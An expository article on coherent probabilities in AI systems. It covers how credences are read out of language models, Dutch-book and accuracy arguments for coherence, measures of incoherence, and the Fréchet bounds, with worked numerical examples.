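# Coherent Probabilities for Compound and Linked Claims in AI Systems

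## What it means for an AI system to give a claim a probability

Many AI systems attach probabilities to statements. A medical model may give a 20% chance that a patient has kidney disease, and a forecasting model a 60% chance that a share price rises tomorrow. A system's credence in a claim is the probability it gives that claim, read as its degree of belief. Credences constrain one another. If a system gives 60% to a rise tomorrow, it should give 40% to no rise, and at most 60% to a rise tomorrow followed by a fall the day after. A set of credences is coherent, roughly, if it satisfies constraints like these. Philosophers and statisticians have studied coherence since the 1920s, mostly in human judgment. Researchers now also study it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

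*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a small example of how coherence fails. A system gives probability 0.7 to "the claim is supported" and, for the same case, 0.6 to "the claim is not supported". Either number might be reasonable alone, but they sum to 1.3 when they should sum to 1, because exactly one of the two statements can be true. An automated fact-checker that accepts any statement scoring above 0.5 would accept both, so what it does with the claim would depend on whether an engineer wrote the question with a "not".

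### Claims, worlds and the axioms

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The words "and", "or", "not" and "if" build compound claims from simpler ones. Let A be "it snowed overnight" and B be "the bus is late". A world is a logically possible assignment of truth values to all the claims under discussion, so A and B allow four worlds. The probabilities below are invented.

| World | Probability | A and B | A or B | If A then B |
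|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, bus late | 0.4 | true | true | true |
| Snow, bus on time | 0.2 | false | true | false |
| No snow, bus late | 0.1 | false | true | true |
| No snow, bus on time | 0.3 | false | false | true |

The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. So P(A) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and P(B) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

The axioms of probability require little more than that no probability is below 0, that a claim true in every world has probability 1, and that when two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. The familiar rules follow from these. For "not", P(not A) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For "or", P(A or B) = 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, where subtracting 0.4 avoids counting the world with snow and a late bus twice. When one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as probable.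 For example, "A and B" implies A, so the probability of "A and B", 0.4, can be no more than the probability of A, 0.6.

Conditional probability is the probability of one claim given that another is true. Calculating it means dropping the worlds where the second claim is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The probability of a late bus given snow is P(B given A) = 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Without snow, it is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The law of total probability combines the two cases, weighted by their own probabilities, to recover the plain probability of a late bus, 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Two claims are independent when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, or equivalently when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Here the product is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but P(A and B) is 0.4 in the table, so snow and late buses are not independent.

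The last column of the table is easy to misread. "If A then B", as logicians use it, is false only when it snows and the bus is on time, so its probability is 0.8. The conditional probability of a late bus given snow is 0.67, and that is almost always the number someone wants when they ask how likely the bus is to be late if it snows.

Claims are linked when their truth values constrain one another, which rules out some possible worlds. In the test that Li and colleagues built, every item has exactly one of three labels, X, Y or Z. Three unconnected claims would allow eight worlds, but "the label is X", "the label is Y" and "the label is Z" allow only three. The credences in these claims must therefore sum to 1, and the credence in "the label is X or Y" must equal the sum of the credences in the first two.

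A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the worlds produces all of them. For the fact-checker there are two worlds, and any distribution over them gives the two statements probabilities x and 1 − x. Credences of 0.7 and 0.6 are therefore incoherent, because they don't sum to 1.

### Where the number comes from

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It does not hold a list of claims with a credence for each, so anyone who wants its probability for a claim has to choose a way of obtaining it, called a readout.

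Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use one film to illustrate three ways to read out a model's confidence in a claim. For the verbal readout, a researcher asks "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and takes the reply, say 75%, at face value. The researcher can instead ask a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers, so that 95 replies of "David Fincher" are taken as a credence of about 0.95. The third way is to write "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and look up the probability the model gives to the token "True".

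Some systems are designed to output probabilities. Jev, from TypeSafe, answers a yes/no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of text. Scientist AI, a design from the non-profit AI safety organisation LawZero, has a Predictor at its core. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) describes how LawZero trains the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability warranted by prior assumptions and evidence together, and penalises inconsistent answers during training. Designing a system to output probabilities does not guarantee that they are coherent, and Jev's developer states that its answers to separate questions need not satisfy the identities above.

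The remaining readout is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. What it measures depends on what they train it to predict. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree, using the model's activations before it had written anything. On factual questions, the probes succeeded at very early layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, a simple word-count classifier that saw only the question matched the probes at those layers, so the early signal may come from the question's wording and not from the model's grasp of the answer.

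These readouts can give different numbers for the same model and the same claim, partly for reasons of principle. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text as people write it will produce "heads" at the rate people write it, which need not be 60%. A model whose task is to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should always answer "heads", so its token probability should be 1. Only a model that reports the chance of heads should produce 0.6. All three outputs are correct for their tasks. Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless developers train a separate estimator, the sound way to get an event's probability is to have the model state it. However, the stated number is itself a sample from the model's output distribution, and Keeling and Street point out that asking again may produce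 a different one.

Other discrepancies come from settings that have nothing to do with the claim. Temperature is a number the user picks to make output more or less predictable. If a model gives "True" and "False" probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 1, it gives 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.63 and 0.37 at temperature 2. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens can also make a hundred answers agree almost perfectly. Keeling and Street grant that there may be a neutral choice (temperature 1, no restriction) but find no positive account of why answer frequencies should then match credences. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explicitly assume this match, which most work on sampling assumes tacitly. A further problem is that token probabilities split across "Yes", "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", and some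 label words are more likely than others whatever the question. Li and colleagues write that an LLM "has no single probability for an answer".

The training text is a third source of disagreement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) imagines a corpus by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it, each with a recognisable style. Suppose 70% of the passages in the first style come from the first author, and 70% of those in the second style come from the second. A model that has learned this corpus perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked in the first style and 0.3 when asked in the second. These are the correct probabilities that the first author is writing. But a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true, so a user who takes the two numbers as answers to one question has been given two credences where there should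 be one. More data would not help, because the model has already fitted its data exactly.

How much the readouts differ seems to depend on the model. In five small Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.086) between stated confidence and the sampling and probe signals, and stated confidence under one question format barely predicted stated confidence under another. The readouts can also give distributions of different shapes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that when a Llama model repeatedly chose a single flight destination, its choices were concentrated on very few answers, but when asked for the whole distribution, it gave a widely spread one. The verbal readout looks better in the strongest current models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that one stated probability predicts such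 a model's other answers and choices nearly as well as all its remaining responses combined. They did not compare the stated probability with token probabilities or probes.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Developers usually judge a system's probabilities by calibration. A system is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Matta and colleagues show that a model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. For example, a model that answers 62% of a set of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.62 has a calibration error of exactly zero.

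A system's calibration also depends on the set of questions. If the 62% is an average of 90% in geography and 34% in chemistry, a constant 0.62 is badly calibrated in both subjects. And if the test contains only positively worded claims, it won't show that the system is incoherent because it also gives 0.62 to their negations.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. It depends on both calibration error and resolution, the extent to which high and low credences separate true claims from false ones. In real systems, one confidence measure can have lower calibration error than another but also lower resolution. On 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence stayed close to the average, much like the constant predictor.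 It had about half the calibration error of agreement among samples, but also half the resolution, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147).

Coherence is different again, because it compares credences only with each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a dogmatic forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster puts all the probability on one possible world and gives every compound claim the 0 or 1 that logic requires, so the forecasts are perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong. Li and colleagues note that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, but the dogmatic forecaster expects this too. Accuracy guarantees coherence only when it is perfect, because credences that match every truth value put all their weight on the actual world.

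Coherence is useful in practice because testing it requires no answer key. A tester can check today whether forecasts about next year are coherent, using only the logical relations among the claims. Passing the check does not show that any of the forecasts is good.

### Whether coherence norms apply to a language model

Calling a person's beliefs incoherent is a criticism, but the same is true for a language model only if the model has something that ought to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. To be irrational is to fall short of a standard of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does. Something is arational if, like a toaster, it isn't subject to that standard at all.

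Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs are correct only if they are true. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken, but someone who only imagines it is not. A model fresh from pre-training has only learned to continue text, so this standard doesn't apply to its internal states. Those states function correctly when they help predict the text, even if they include a model of the world, because a false world model that helped with prediction would serve just as well. There is also no reason to require the model to be coherent, since the text it has to reproduce is full of people contradicting one another. Hofweber and colleagues think later training can change this. When developers reward truthful answers, choose training text for its truth, or connect the model to the world through perception, truth can become part of the function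 of the model's states. Those states may then count as beliefs, and contradictions among them would interfere with that function because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

Extending the argument from belief to credence requires a number, which is found by asking the model whether a claim is true, adding up the probabilities of all forms of assent, and dividing by the total for assent and dissent. If assent gets 0.56, dissent 0.14 and evasions the remaining 0.30, the credence is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8. This definition does not assume coherence, because the model is asked about a claim and its negation separately, and the two credences need not sum to 1. However, a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce shows that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world. For example, changing credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation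 to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the Brier score whether the claim is true or false. A system that aims at truth therefore has reason to be coherent.

Keeling and Street reject this way of computing a credence. It discards replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does, and nobody has a principled way to merge a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave such replies out because they treat them as comments on the model's own confidence, which researchers may later want to compare with its credence. That is a reason to keep the two separate, but it does not show that the ratio measures strength of belief. Keeling and Street also find it plausible that language models have credences at all, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes can recover a statement's truth value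 from a model's activations better than chance, but this shows only that the activations contain that information.

Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not quite the same as what is true. They also concede that their definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers and fails for a model that lies. Finally, they acknowledge that a model tuned for truthfulness is still a model of contradictory text, so an inconsistent answer might reflect irrationality or accurate imitation. This last point matters most for anyone running tests, because all current models have this kind of training history and testers cannot identify the cause from an incoherent answer alone.

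Andrews and Sarkar more modestly treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its "true" beliefs. This avoids the dispute about belief and loses little of practical use, because a fact-checker that accepts both a statement and its negation is malfunctioning whether or not it believes anything. But it limits the diagnosis. As Matta and colleagues observe, a violation shows only that the underlying credences are incoherent, that the readout misreports them, or both.

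Smolin and Wilder take up the interpretationist view, on which a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They gave a range of models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each case in kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single inferred number per case, read as a degree of belief, predicted the responses well. It did much worse for weak models. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Other philosophers ask for more than prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, count coherence among the requirements for calling an internal state a belief, but hold that coherence alone is too weak to pick beliefs out. Exact coherence may also be too strict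 a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence, but the models' probabilities generally needed only modest adjustment to become coherent, which is a reason to treat coherence as a matter of degree.

A remaining question is whose credences have to cohere. When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case several times from the same starting point, about half the variation in its stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning it had followed. One model can therefore have different credences in two sessions because it reasoned differently in each. A persona can have a similar effect. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, therefore recommends fixing one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, since it is unclear whether a model's answers in different roles should agree.

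## Why incoherent probabilities are a fault, and how to measure it

A system that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation breaks the rule that the two must add up to 1. We still need to explain why this is bad, and how much worse 0.7 and 0.6 are than, say, 0.51 and 0.50. The oldest answer treats credences as prices for bets. Frank Ramsey suggested it in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti made it into a theorem in the 1930s.

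### Bets that lose in every world

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. For a system with credence 0.7 in A, a fair price for the ticket is $0.70, and the system should be equally willing to buy or sell at that price. Its credence of 0.6 in not-A makes $0.60 a fair price for a ticket on not-A. If an opponent sells the system both tickets for a total of $1.30, exactly one ticket wins, so the opponent pays back $1 and keeps $0.30. The two bets form a Dutch book because the system's own credences set the prices and it loses whether A is true or false. The stake on each ticket is the $1 it pays if it wins, so the stakes total $2 and the opponent gains $0.15 per dollar staked.

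If the credences sum to less than 1, the opponent buys the tickets instead. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses an example in which someone has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The opponent pays $0.40 for both tickets and collects $1, gaining $0.60, or $0.30 per dollar staked.

According to de Finetti's theorem, a finite set of credences allows no Dutch book if and only if it is coherent. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (Negri, 2018) proves that incoherent credences allow a Dutch book by constructing one for each violation of the axioms. For "or", the proof uses the fact that the truth values of "A or B" and "A and B" have the same sum as those of A and B in every world. Suppose a system has credence 0.6 in snow, 0.5 in a late bus, 0.4 in both, and 0.8 in "snow or a late bus", which should be 0.7. Using tickets that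 pay $1 if their claim is true, an opponent sells the system the "or" and "and" tickets for $1.20 and buys tickets on the two simple claims for $1.10. The payouts cancel in every world, so the opponent keeps $0.10.

A geometric argument covers every case. Each world corresponds to a list of truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For A and not-A, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Credences are coherent exactly when they are an average of these lists, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) credits this result to de Finetti. For A and not-A, the averages fill the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (0.7, 0.6) lies off this segment, so those credences are incoherent. With more claims, the averages fill a solid with flat faces and no dents, whose corners are worlds.

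Suppose first that the credences lie in this set, so some weighting of the worlds produces them. Under that weighting, each ticket's price equals its average payout, so the opponent's average gain is zero whatever bets they choose. The gains therefore can't be positive in every world, which means there is no Dutch book.

Now suppose that the credences p lie outside the set, and let c be the nearest point inside it. For each claim, the opponent takes a stake equal to that claim's coordinate of c − p, buying if it is positive and selling if it is negative. In a world with truth values v, these bets gain

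(c − p)·(v − p) = |c − p|² + (c − p)·(v − c).

The last term can't be negative. If it were, a small step from c towards v would stay inside the set and end closer to p, so c would not be the nearest point. The opponent therefore gains at least |c − p|² in every world. For (0.7, 0.6), the nearest coherent pair is (0.55, 0.45). Both coordinates of c − p are −0.15, so the recipe is to sell equal amounts of both tickets, as above.

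### A rival that is closer to the truth in every world

Joyce's theorem guarantees that a more accurate pair exists, and the nearest point is an example. The table gives the summed squared errors for the original pair and for this one.

| Credences in A and not-A | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
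| Improvement | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The improvement of 0.045 is the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.15² + 0.15². In general, moving from p to the nearest coherent point c reduces the squared error in world v by |c − p|² + 2(c − p)·(v − c). The second term is never negative, so the reduction is at least |c − p|² in every world. Philosophers say that c accuracy-dominates p.

This works for many scores besides squared error. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they announce what they actually believe. For example, someone who believes a claim to degree 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from announcing 0.6 and a worse 0.2425 from announcing 0.65. Predd and colleagues prove that under any continuous proper rule, summed over the claims, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores strictly better in every world. They also prove that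 if a forecast is coherent, no different forecast does at least as well in every world. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines which conditions on the scoring rule such results need.

De Finetti gave one argument for coherence from betting and another from squared error. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that he showed both lead to the same concept of coherence. If a system's probabilities are incoherent, there is a set of bets at those probabilities that loses money whatever happens, and another set of probabilities that has a lower squared error whatever happens. A coherent system has neither problem.

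### Arbitrage profit

An opponent who doubles every stake doubles the gain, although the credences are no worse than before. To measure incoherence, one therefore has to limit the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit their sum to 1 and call the largest gain the opponent can then guarantee the arbitrage profit. Let pᵢ be the credence in claim i, bᵢ the stake on it (negative for selling), and Mᵢⱼ its truth value in world j. The arbitrage profit is the largest g for which some stakes satisfy

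Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ g for every world j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves, although the number of worlds can double with each added claim.

The arbitrage profit is also the distance from the credences p to the nearest coherent credences q, measured by the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|. The opponent chooses stakes to maximise the gain in the least favourable world. Allowing probability distributions over worlds doesn't change that worst-case gain, because an average over worlds can't be lower than the lowest gain among them. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the distribution is chosen first, to keep the gain low, and the opponent then replies. Each distribution fixes a coherent set of credences q, and the opponent's best reply is to put the whole stake on the claim where q and p differ most, for an average gain equal to that difference.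 The smallest such gain over all coherent q is the arbitrage profit. For 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.15, because both credences have to fall by 0.15 and any other repair moves one of them further.

Andrews and Sarkar give a real example from a model forecasting a share's return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should sum to the third but fall short by 0.0334. Buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the wide one gains 0.0111 whatever the return turns out to be. Equivalently, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent.

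Treating the profit as a distance also shows how much of it could come from rounding. Rounding to four decimal places moves each credence by at most 0.00005, so it can add at most 0.00005 to the profit.

Adding claims to the set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. The profits from separate faults also can't be summed. A system that gives 0.7 and 0.6 to a claim and its negation, and makes the same mistake about an unrelated claim, still has an arbitrage profit of 0.15, because the opponent has to divide the same total stake between the two mistakes.

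### Rival measures

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, had already set out several ways to scale a sure loss. They measure the size of a bet by its stake, by the most the system could lose on it, or by the most the opponent could lose on it. They combine several bets by taking the sum of the sizes or the largest size. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, connect these betting measures to distances that computer scientists had developed separately to find contradictions in databases of probabilities. The table applies four of the measures to the credences 0.7 and 0.6.

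| Quantity limited to 1 | Largest sure loss | Matching distance to coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the stakes (arbitrage profit) | 0.15 | Largest change in one credence |
| Largest single stake | 0.30 | Sum of the changes in all credences |
| Sum of the system's possible losses | 0.23 | Largest proportional cut in a credence |
| Sum of the opponent's possible losses | 0.43 | Largest proportional rise in 1 minus a credence |

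The second measure adds up separate faults, so it suits someone who wants the total incoherence in a large set. De Bona and Finger adapted it from a proposal by the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed only stakes of −1, 0 or 1. They prove that for some incoherent credences, no Dutch book can be made with those three stakes, so they allow any stake from −1 to 1.

The measures based on possible losses give odd results at the extremes. Suppose a system has credence 0.01 in a contradiction. It pays $0.01 for a ticket that can't win and loses everything it put at risk, so the third measure gives it the maximum score of 1. A credence of 0.9 in it also scores 1. The arbitrage profits are $0.01 and $0.90, which fits the intuition that the second mistake is far worse. Schervish and colleagues make the same point about quantities whose value is certain.

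De Bona and Finger prove that a measure of incoherence based only on the smallest contradictory groups of claims cannot meet two other reasonable requirements together: being zero exactly when the credences are coherent, and changing smoothly as the credences change. Suppose a system gives 0.51 to "it snows and the bus is late", 0.50 to "it snows and the bus is on time" and 0.80 to "it snows". The first two claims exclude each other, but their credences sum to 1.01, so they are incoherent on their own, with a profit of 0.005. The 0.80 is compatible with either of the other credences alone, so "it snows" belongs to no smallest contradictory group, and the measure would leave it out.

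But the first two credences should sum to the third, 0.80, and they exceed it by 0.21, which gives a profit of 0.07 across three tickets. If the 0.51 falls to 0.50, the first two become coherent with each other but still contradict the 0.80. A measure that ignored the 0.80 until then would fall smoothly towards zero as the 0.51 approached 0.50, and then jump. De Bona and Finger therefore weaken the requirement that a measure ignore claims like the 0.80. A tester who scored only the smallest contradictions would understate the profit by a factor of 14.

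Another family of measures is based on accuracy. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) choose a function that measures the dissimilarity between two credences, sum it over the claims, and find the coherent set of credences with the smallest total. Their conditions on the function ensure that this nearest set is unique whenever some coherent set has a finite total. Arbitrage profit doesn't guarantee a unique nearest set, because credences in claims that don't contribute to the largest fault can often change a little without affecting it.

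The choice of function matters most near 0 and 1. Squared distance gives the same score to 0.55 and 0.55 as to 0.99 and 0.11, because both pairs sum to 1.10. The function that matches the logarithmic scoring rule, binary KL divergence, is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where q is the system's credence and p its coherent replacement. It gives the first pair about 0.010 and the second about 0.057. It also repairs the second pair differently, to about 0.966 and 0.034, where squared distance gives 0.94 and 0.06. This is sensible if a credence of 0.99 usually reflects strong evidence. If the system is simply overconfident, it protects the worse number.

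When the distance matches the scoring rule in this way, the degree of incoherence is the largest improvement in score that any rival set of probabilities can guarantee. Predd and colleagues' proof shows that the nearest coherent set improves the score by at least this much in every world. No rival can guarantee more, because under a distribution that produces the nearest coherent set, adopting that set improves the score by exactly this amount on average, and adopting any other set improves it by less.

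### Systems that never bet

Most language models never bet, so nobody can win money from them. Andrews and Sarkar accept this and use arbitrage profit only as a measure of incoherence. It is still fair to ask why vulnerability to bets that a model never places should count as a fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that some versions of the argument have the agent actually accept the bets, while others claim only that its degrees of belief, or credences, make them acceptable. The second version doesn't need an opponent to offer the bets. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* develops it by analogy with logic. Just as sentences are inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true, credences are incoherent if the bets they make fair together lose under every interpretation. The sure loss is then a symptom of contradictory valuations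 of the bets.

This will not satisfy someone who doubts that contradictory valuations matter in a system that never acts on them. The accuracy argument is a better reply because it applies to a system that only reports probabilities. If such a system is incoherent, its developer can identify, before learning any outcome, a coherent report that is certain to be closer to the truth.

However, the reply depends on measuring accuracy with a proper scoring rule. Under absolute error, the pair 0.7 and 0.6 has a total error of 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if A is false. The pair 0.55 and 0.45 has the same totals, and no other pair does better in both cases. So a critic who prefers absolute error can reject the argument. The usual defence is that absolute error rewards exaggeration. In Predd and colleagues' example, a forecaster who believes a claim to degree 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.48 from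 announcing 0.6 but 0.47 from announcing 0.65, and would minimise the expected error by announcing 1. Developers therefore have a good reason not to train a model on absolute error, since doing so would teach the model to hide its uncertainty.

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* that the history of science is full of counterexamples to the standard scoring rules, so these rules can't capture everything that makes beliefs valuable. This broader objection is a serious problem for philosophers who want to derive all of rationality from accuracy, but it matters less for an AI forecaster. A developer who already judges the forecaster by squared error has to admit that an incoherent forecast has more of it than necessary.

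The accuracy argument also applies to action, even when no one is betting. Levinstein observes that a credence further from the truth is more likely to lead to a wrong decision, and that averaging the losses over possible decisions yields the kinds of inaccuracy measure that philosophers already accept. Suppose, for example, that someone acts on a claim only if their credence x exceeds a threshold t, and that the loss is t for acting on a false claim and 1 − t for failing to act on a true one. These losses make t the right threshold. If the claim is true, the person errs when t is above x, and the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − x)²/2. If it is false, they err when t is below x, and the average loss is x²/2. Both are half the squared error. So if the users of a fact-checker have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and as many ask about A as about not-A, their average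 loss would be lower if it gave the two claims probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 than if it gave them 0.7 and 0.6, whichever claim is true.

### Why near misses count

No person or model with thousands of credences is exactly coherent, and for large sets of claims even checking coherence may take too much computation. Partial repairs still help. De Bona and Staffel prove that, for suitable measures, moving incoherent credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set makes them both less incoherent and more accurate in every possible world. For example, suppose a model gives A a credence of 0.7 and not-A a credence of 0.6. Moving these a third of the way, to 0.65 and 0.55, cuts the arbitrage profit from 0.15 to 0.10. It also cuts the squared error by 0.025 whether A is true or false, more than half of the 0.045 reduction from moving all the way.

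The result covers only moves along this line. In general, a less incoherent system can easily be less accurate. Credences of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in not-A are coherent, but if A is true their squared error is 1.62, against 0.45 for the incoherent pair. A less incoherent system misses out on less accuracy that it could have had for certain. It is still an open question whether this makes one system better than another when neither is more accurate in every world.

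Konek's coin example, with credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, shows that moving to the nearest coherent credences can also be the wrong correction. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. But if the believer knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, the credence in heads is already right, and the sensible correction is to raise the credence in tails to 0.8. This gives an expected squared error of 0.32, although it does worse than the original pair if the coin lands heads.

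The same holds for decisions. Konek considers a choice between one option worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and another worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. A credence in heads below 1/3 favours the second option, which has an expected value of 4.6 at the true chance. Moving both credences to 0.5 reduces the arbitrage profit to zero, but it also raises the credence in heads above 1/3, which switches the choice to the first option, with an expected value of only 3.8. Konek concludes that openness to Dutch books is a sign of a practical defect but a poor measure of how well credences guide action. Someone repairing a model's probabilities can therefore use logic to find two numbers that conflict, but needs evidence to decide which one to change.

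### Coherence as mutual support

Philosophers also use "coherence" in a different sense, to mean how well claims fit together. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, take an example from Laurence BonJour. "All ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" support one another, while "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday" do not. A system's credences can be probabilistically coherent for either set. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that attitudes aren't positively coherent merely because they aren't incoherent, since otherwise unrelated attitudes would qualify.

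The simplest measure of mutual support is a ratio that the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed:

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ)).

The measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if they were independent. A value of 1 means no support overall, and a value above 1 means the claims are true together more often than independence would predict. With credences of 0.6 in snow, 0.5 in a late bus and 0.4 in both, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.33. For the ravens, Bovens and Hartmann imagine a birdwatcher who gives "all ravens are black" and "this bird is a raven" a probability of 1/4 each and treats them as independent. The bird is black with probability 1/4 if it is not a raven, and 1/10 if it is a raven but not all ravens are black. The ratio is then about 3.7, compared with 1 for the three unrelated claims.

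But the claims' improbability also raises the ratio. Two equivalent claims fit together as well as any two claims can, yet if each has probability 0.9, their ratio is 0.9 / 0.81, or about 1.11, which is lower than the ratio for snow and a late bus.

Bovens and Hartmann instead argue that mutual support should make people more confident in what they hear from independent, partly reliable sources. The sources must be independent because witnesses who agreed on a story beforehand add no evidence by telling it consistently. This calls for caution with language models, since several answers from one model come from the same training and can't count as independent sources.

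For each set of claims, Bovens and Hartmann divide the confidence that the reports produce by the confidence they would have produced if the claims had been equivalent, with the same probability of all being true. For two claims, let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that none, one or both are false, and let x be a source's false-positive rate divided by its true-positive rate, so that lower x means greater reliability. The measure is

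(a₀ + (1 − a₀)x²) / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²).

But the ranking can depend on x. In a version of their example, detectives are looking for a body in one of 100 equally likely squares of a map. In one case, two witnesses each name 20 squares, of which 10 overlap. In another, they each name 23, of which 12 overlap. With x = 0.5, the first pair of reports scores higher, 0.867 to 0.861. With x = 0.1, the second does, 0.867 to 0.858. How well two claims fit together shouldn't depend on who reports them, so Bovens and Hartmann call one set more coherent than another only when it scores higher at every level of reliability. This test ranks many pairs of sets, including the ravens against the unrelated claims, but it can't rank others, such as the two pairs of witness reports.

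## How to assign probabilities to conjunctions, disjunctions and chains

Suppose a proof rests on ten lemmas, smaller results that together imply the theorem. A proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, has confirmed lemmas 1 to 7, so they get credence 1 for now. Nobody has checked the other three. Their author gives lemma 8 a credence of 0.95 and lemmas 9 and 10 a credence of 0.90 each. Given these credences, any probability from 0.75 to 0.90 that all ten lemmas are true is coherent. Many people would multiply the credences and report about 0.77, which is one value in that range.

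### The Fréchet bounds

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains where such limits come from with a matchbox. The box has length 1, and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 lie lengthwise inside it. The matches stand for claims A and B, and the stretch where they overlap stands for "A and B". They can't overlap by more than the shorter match, 0.8. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they fit into the box only if they overlap by at least 0.7. For any two claims,

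max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The part of the box that at least one match covers stands for "A or B". It is at least as long as the longer match, and no longer than the two matches together or the whole box:

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If A and B are not logically linked, sliding the matches produces every value in between, so the probabilities of A and B determine only an interval for the probability of the compound claim.

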